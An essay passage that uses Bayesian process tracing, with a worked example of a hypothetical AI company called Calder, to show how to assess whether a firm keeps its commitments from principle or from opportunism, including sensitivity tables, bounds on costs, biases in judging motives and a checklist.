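In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to applying Bayesian reasoning to single historical cases, Fairfield and Charman (2017) explain that each new item of evidence has to be weighed in light of the items already counted. In a 1964 Los Angeles robbery case, the prosecutor failed to do this and had a mathematician multiply the frequencies of a bearded man, a man with a moustache, a blonde woman, a ponytail, a mixed-race couple and a yellow convertible. The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too, so those frequencies should not have been multiplied as if they were independent.

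Companies produce a lot of evidence that isn't independent. A press release, an interview with the chief executive and a blog post about the same withdrawal count as one piece of evidence, however many articles they generate.

### How fragile the answer is

Calder's 64% looks more precise than it is, because the ratio for the weakened promise was a guess and other guesses would have been just as defensible.

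| Ratio for the weakened promise | Final odds | Probability that Calder is principled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 78% |

Whether Calder looks more likely to be principled or opportunist therefore depends on one contestable number. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and think the method is most useful for finding out where people disagree. A critic of Calder who chose 0.2 and a supporter who chose 0.8 might agree about everything else. They could then look for evidence about why the company weakened that promise instead of arguing about its character in general. Hampson and a colleague tried something similar. They separately built models of the same criminal verdict and found comparing the two particularly instructive.

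The starting odds matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a blood test that would match an innocent person 5% of the time. If the chance that the defendant left the blood was 1% before the test, a match raises it to about 17%, far below the 95% that many people would assume. In Calder's case, a reader who started at 20% should end at 31%, and one who started at 80% should end at 88%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that a researcher can report only the combined likelihood ratio, here 1.8, and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

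A third problem is that the calculation compared principle with only one rival explanation. This is harder to see because changing the numbers in the table would not reveal it. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

A third possible explanation is that Calder's chief executive, a hired manager with few shares, grew up in the country the company left and insisted on leaving, while the company otherwise behaves like an opportunist. This explanation predicts the withdrawal as well as principle does, and the rest of the evidence as well as opportunism does. If an assessor starts by giving the three explanations equal probability, the chief executive's personal cause ends up at 52%, principle at 31% and plain opportunism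 at 17%. How long she will stay then matters to anyone who relies on the withdrawal.

### How much the company will pay

Even a careful 64% is only the probability of a yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to know how much a company would give up. Fairfield and Charman suggest grading mixed motives. In their example, a president who broke a promise to protect domestic industry may have acted predominantly for the voters' good, predominantly for private gain, or from one of three mixtures of the two. With companies, an assessor can often go further and estimate how much money the company would give up.

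Staying out of the country has cost Calder $40 million, net of what it expected to gain in reputation, so it values staying out at $40 million or more. It dropped its promise on testing when keeping it would have cost $300 million net, so it valued that promise at less than $300 million.

The $40 million and $300 million bounds apply to different commitments, so we can't conclude that Calder will pay some amount between them for its principles. Calder would have behaved the same way if it valued not helping a government hunt dissidents at $2 billion and outside testing at $5 million. Such differences also occur in practice, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week.

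Useful ranges come from repeated tests of the same commitment. If the country's market grows and Calder stays out at a net loss of $90 million, its lower bound rises to $90 million. If it later goes back when staying out would cost $250 million, the assessor has a range of $90 million to $250 million. Someone deciding whether to rely on the withdrawal could then be fairly confident that Calder would resist a temptation of $60 million, and should expect it to give in to one of $400 million.

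Bounds also may not hold under new leaders, who may value different things. Google stayed out of Chinese search under one chief executive and secretly built a censored search app under another. When control changes hands, the assessor should treat the old bounds as a starting guess, and trust them more where a contract or an outside trustee limits what the new leaders can do.

The bounds are also only as reliable as the estimates behind them. If Calder's net loss could have been anywhere from $10 million to $70 million, the safe lower bound is $10 million. If the publicity might have repaid the whole loss, there is no lower bound.

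The company's wealth affects how far a bound on what it would give up can be applied to later decisions. Horner, Btesh and colleagues, in *When giving more makes you look worse*, model how people judge a giver whose resources they can't see, and argue that people should average over the resources the giver might have. If Calder makes a profit of $400 million a year, the $40 million it gave up in its first withdrawal is a tenth of that profit. If its profit grows to $8 billion, the same sum is half a per cent. Nobody can tell from the first withdrawal whether it would then give up a tenth of its profit or only another $40 million.

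People seem able to estimate how strong someone's motives are without any training. In two studies, Quillien et al. (2023) showed a total of 200 Americans just two choices in which a partner traded their own gain against someone else's. The participants then predicted the partner's other choices, and the valuations they had inferred matched those of a statistically ideal observer. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) also models observers who estimate a person's degrees of self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt from how that person divides money. But these experiments showed the costs and benefits openly, which companies seldom do.

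### Where judgments of motive go wrong

People are worse at judging a company's good deed when the company also benefits from it. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, asked 601 people to rate the morality of a resort owner whose company was run only to make money. When the company cleaned up a beach for its guests and advertised it, he scored 6.53 out of 9. When it cleaned the beach and hardly anyone knew, he scored 6.98, about the same as when it had only refurbished its kitchen and pool (7.15). The owner who helped the local wildlife and publicised it scored lowest.

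Hafenbrädl argues that the penalty arises because people reserve praise for those who made a sacrifice, and treat anyone else who claims it as a cheat. Being open about the benefit removes the penalty. In another of the experiments, a drug company's owner told lenders about her plan to give a medicine to the poor. When she kept quiet about the profit she expected, she scored 6.32, lower than an owner with no charitable plan (7.45). When she disclosed the profit, she scored 7.99.

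The resort owner had the same motive and did the same clean-up whether or not he advertised, so his scores differed because people reacted to his claiming credit. An assessor should keep that reaction out of the likelihood ratio. Companies that admit they expect to benefit from safety, as Anthropic does with its race to the top, will probably be resented less, but an opportunist can make the same admission once it learns that candour reduces resentment.

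Workers' resentment can still cost a company money. In an experiment with an Italian firm, Cassar and Meier (*Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, 2017) found that charitable incentives backfired when the firm used them to get more effort out of its workers. The effect was strongest among workers who didn't care about the cause and saw the incentive only as a clue to what their employer was like. A company that expects its staff to see a gesture as self-serving should expect less reputational benefit from it, so making the gesture anyway is slightly better evidence of principle.

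The comparison researchers choose can also change what they conclude about the public. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine a health insurer that paid them less than they had hoped, and to rate the insurer from 1 to 7.

| | The insurer used AI | The insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had said it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It had said it did not | 2.12 | 3.39 |

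Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare insurers that made the same claim, and conclude that a false denial does great damage and a false boast does none. A comparison of insurers that did the same thing shows that the false boast lowers the rating by 0.95 points and the false denial by only 0.37. The second comparison seems fairer for judging a company's honesty, because the insurers differ only in whether they lied about their conduct.

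#### Cynicism that no evidence could disprove

*Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) defines cynicism as the attitude that people are primarily motivated by self-interest. A cynic can be right about a given company, but cynicism becomes a problem when it explains every possible act the same way, for example by treating giving up profit as advertising and keeping it as greed. Sincerity doesn't help the company either, because, as *The Cynic's Conundrum* notes, a cynic can claim that low motives better explain someone's overall pattern of behaviour even when high motives dominate their conscious thoughts.

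If an opportunist would keep an expensive promise just as often as a principled company, it would also break one just as often. For example, if both would keep the promise 90% of the time, both would break it 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1 in either case, so neither outcome helps tell them apart. A cynic who dismisses the promises Calder kept on these grounds can't still hold the broken one against it.

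The same arithmetic applies to a company's loyal supporters. If they argue that a principled company would drop promises as readily as an opportunist whenever strategy required it, they cannot count the promises the company keeps as evidence of principle.

Someone who starts at 20% and moves to 31% after looking at Calder's record is a sceptic, but hasn't made this kind of mistake. Giving the industry pledge a ratio of 1 isn't cynical either. Rosenstock warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intended, because doubts about the signal then sound like accusations of bad faith. Calder's managers may have been completely sincere when they signed the pledge, but outsiders can't learn that from a signature every rival also gave.

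#### Trust that spreads too far

In two studies, Marín, Cuestas and Román found that consumers inferred better motives for a company's good works when they thought the company was good at its business. Although ability is a good reason to expect a company's products to work, it is a poor reason to think the company would give up money for a principle. Very capable opportunists may also be the hardest to detect.

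A single good act can mislead in a similar way. Calder's withdrawal is some evidence of how it will treat other repressive governments, but much weaker evidence of how it handles its customers' data. An assessor who wants to know about the latter should examine its data practices directly.

#### Judging by the outcome

Suppose Calder releases a model without the outside tests it once promised, and nothing goes wrong. Risks, like profits, have to be judged by what the company expected at the time, so the assessor should ask what Calder's own engineers thought the chance of harm was on the day of release, even though its supporters will say the tests were unnecessary. People can judge a choice separately from its outcome. In Quillien et al.'s studies, participants were angrier at partners who put less value on others' welfare, even when the total payoffs were the same.

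#### Choosing only famous cases

Newspapers report the refusal that led to a lawsuit and ignore the contracts a company quietly signed. Suppose repressive governments asked Calder for its models 40 times and it refused twice, both times in public. Someone relying on press coverage would see a company that always refuses, though it agreed 95% of the time. Critics who collect only scandals make the opposite mistake. An assessor can avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance which cases to count, such as every government contract worth more than $10 million from the past three years, and then counting all of them.

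Witnesses need the same care. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reports that people discount advice from those who stand to gain by manipulating them, though less so if the adviser seems benevolent. It also reports that incentives increase trust when the adviser and listener share the pay-off. The assessor should therefore check whether a former manager who criticises Calder now works for a competitor, and whether the colleague who contradicts him still owns Calder shares.

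### A checklist

Hampson's checklist for judges turns this kind of reasoning into plain questions that need no numbers. It is a first version that nobody has yet tested in practice, but the approach suits companies well, since the numbers are the weakest part of any such assessment. An assessor could ask:

1. Did the company take a decision, and what would have happened otherwise?
2. Which explanations are possible besides principle and reputation?
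3. How likely was each piece of evidence under each explanation?
4. Does any item overlap with one already counted?
5. What was the starting estimate, and would a different one change the verdict?
6. What is the most the company has given up for this particular commitment under its present leaders, and at what price did it give way?
7. What rule selected the cases?
8. Would a rival, or a critic of the company, get the same treatment for the same conduct?

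### Predictions that would change the verdict

The assessor should also write down in advance, with dates, what would change the estimate and by how much. These are possible predictions for Calder over the next two years. Each is considered separately, starting from the 64% estimate, and the probabilities are again stipulated.

| Event | Chance if principled | Chance if opportunist | Verdict if it happens | Verdict if it doesn't |
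|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder stays out of the country although the market there has doubled | 80% | 40% | 78% | 38% |
| It has outsiders test its next model before release, even if a rival releases first | 60% | 30% | 78% | 51% |
| Its lobbyists privately oppose a bill that would weaken testing rules | 50% | 20% | 82% | 53% |
| It signs the next industry pledge | 95% | 95% | 64% | 64% |

Returning to the country would count most against Calder, because most principled companies would have stayed out. Failing to oppose the bill would count less, since half of principled companies wouldn't have opposed it either. The next pledge can't change the verdict whatever Calder does, so the assessor doesn't need to wait for it.
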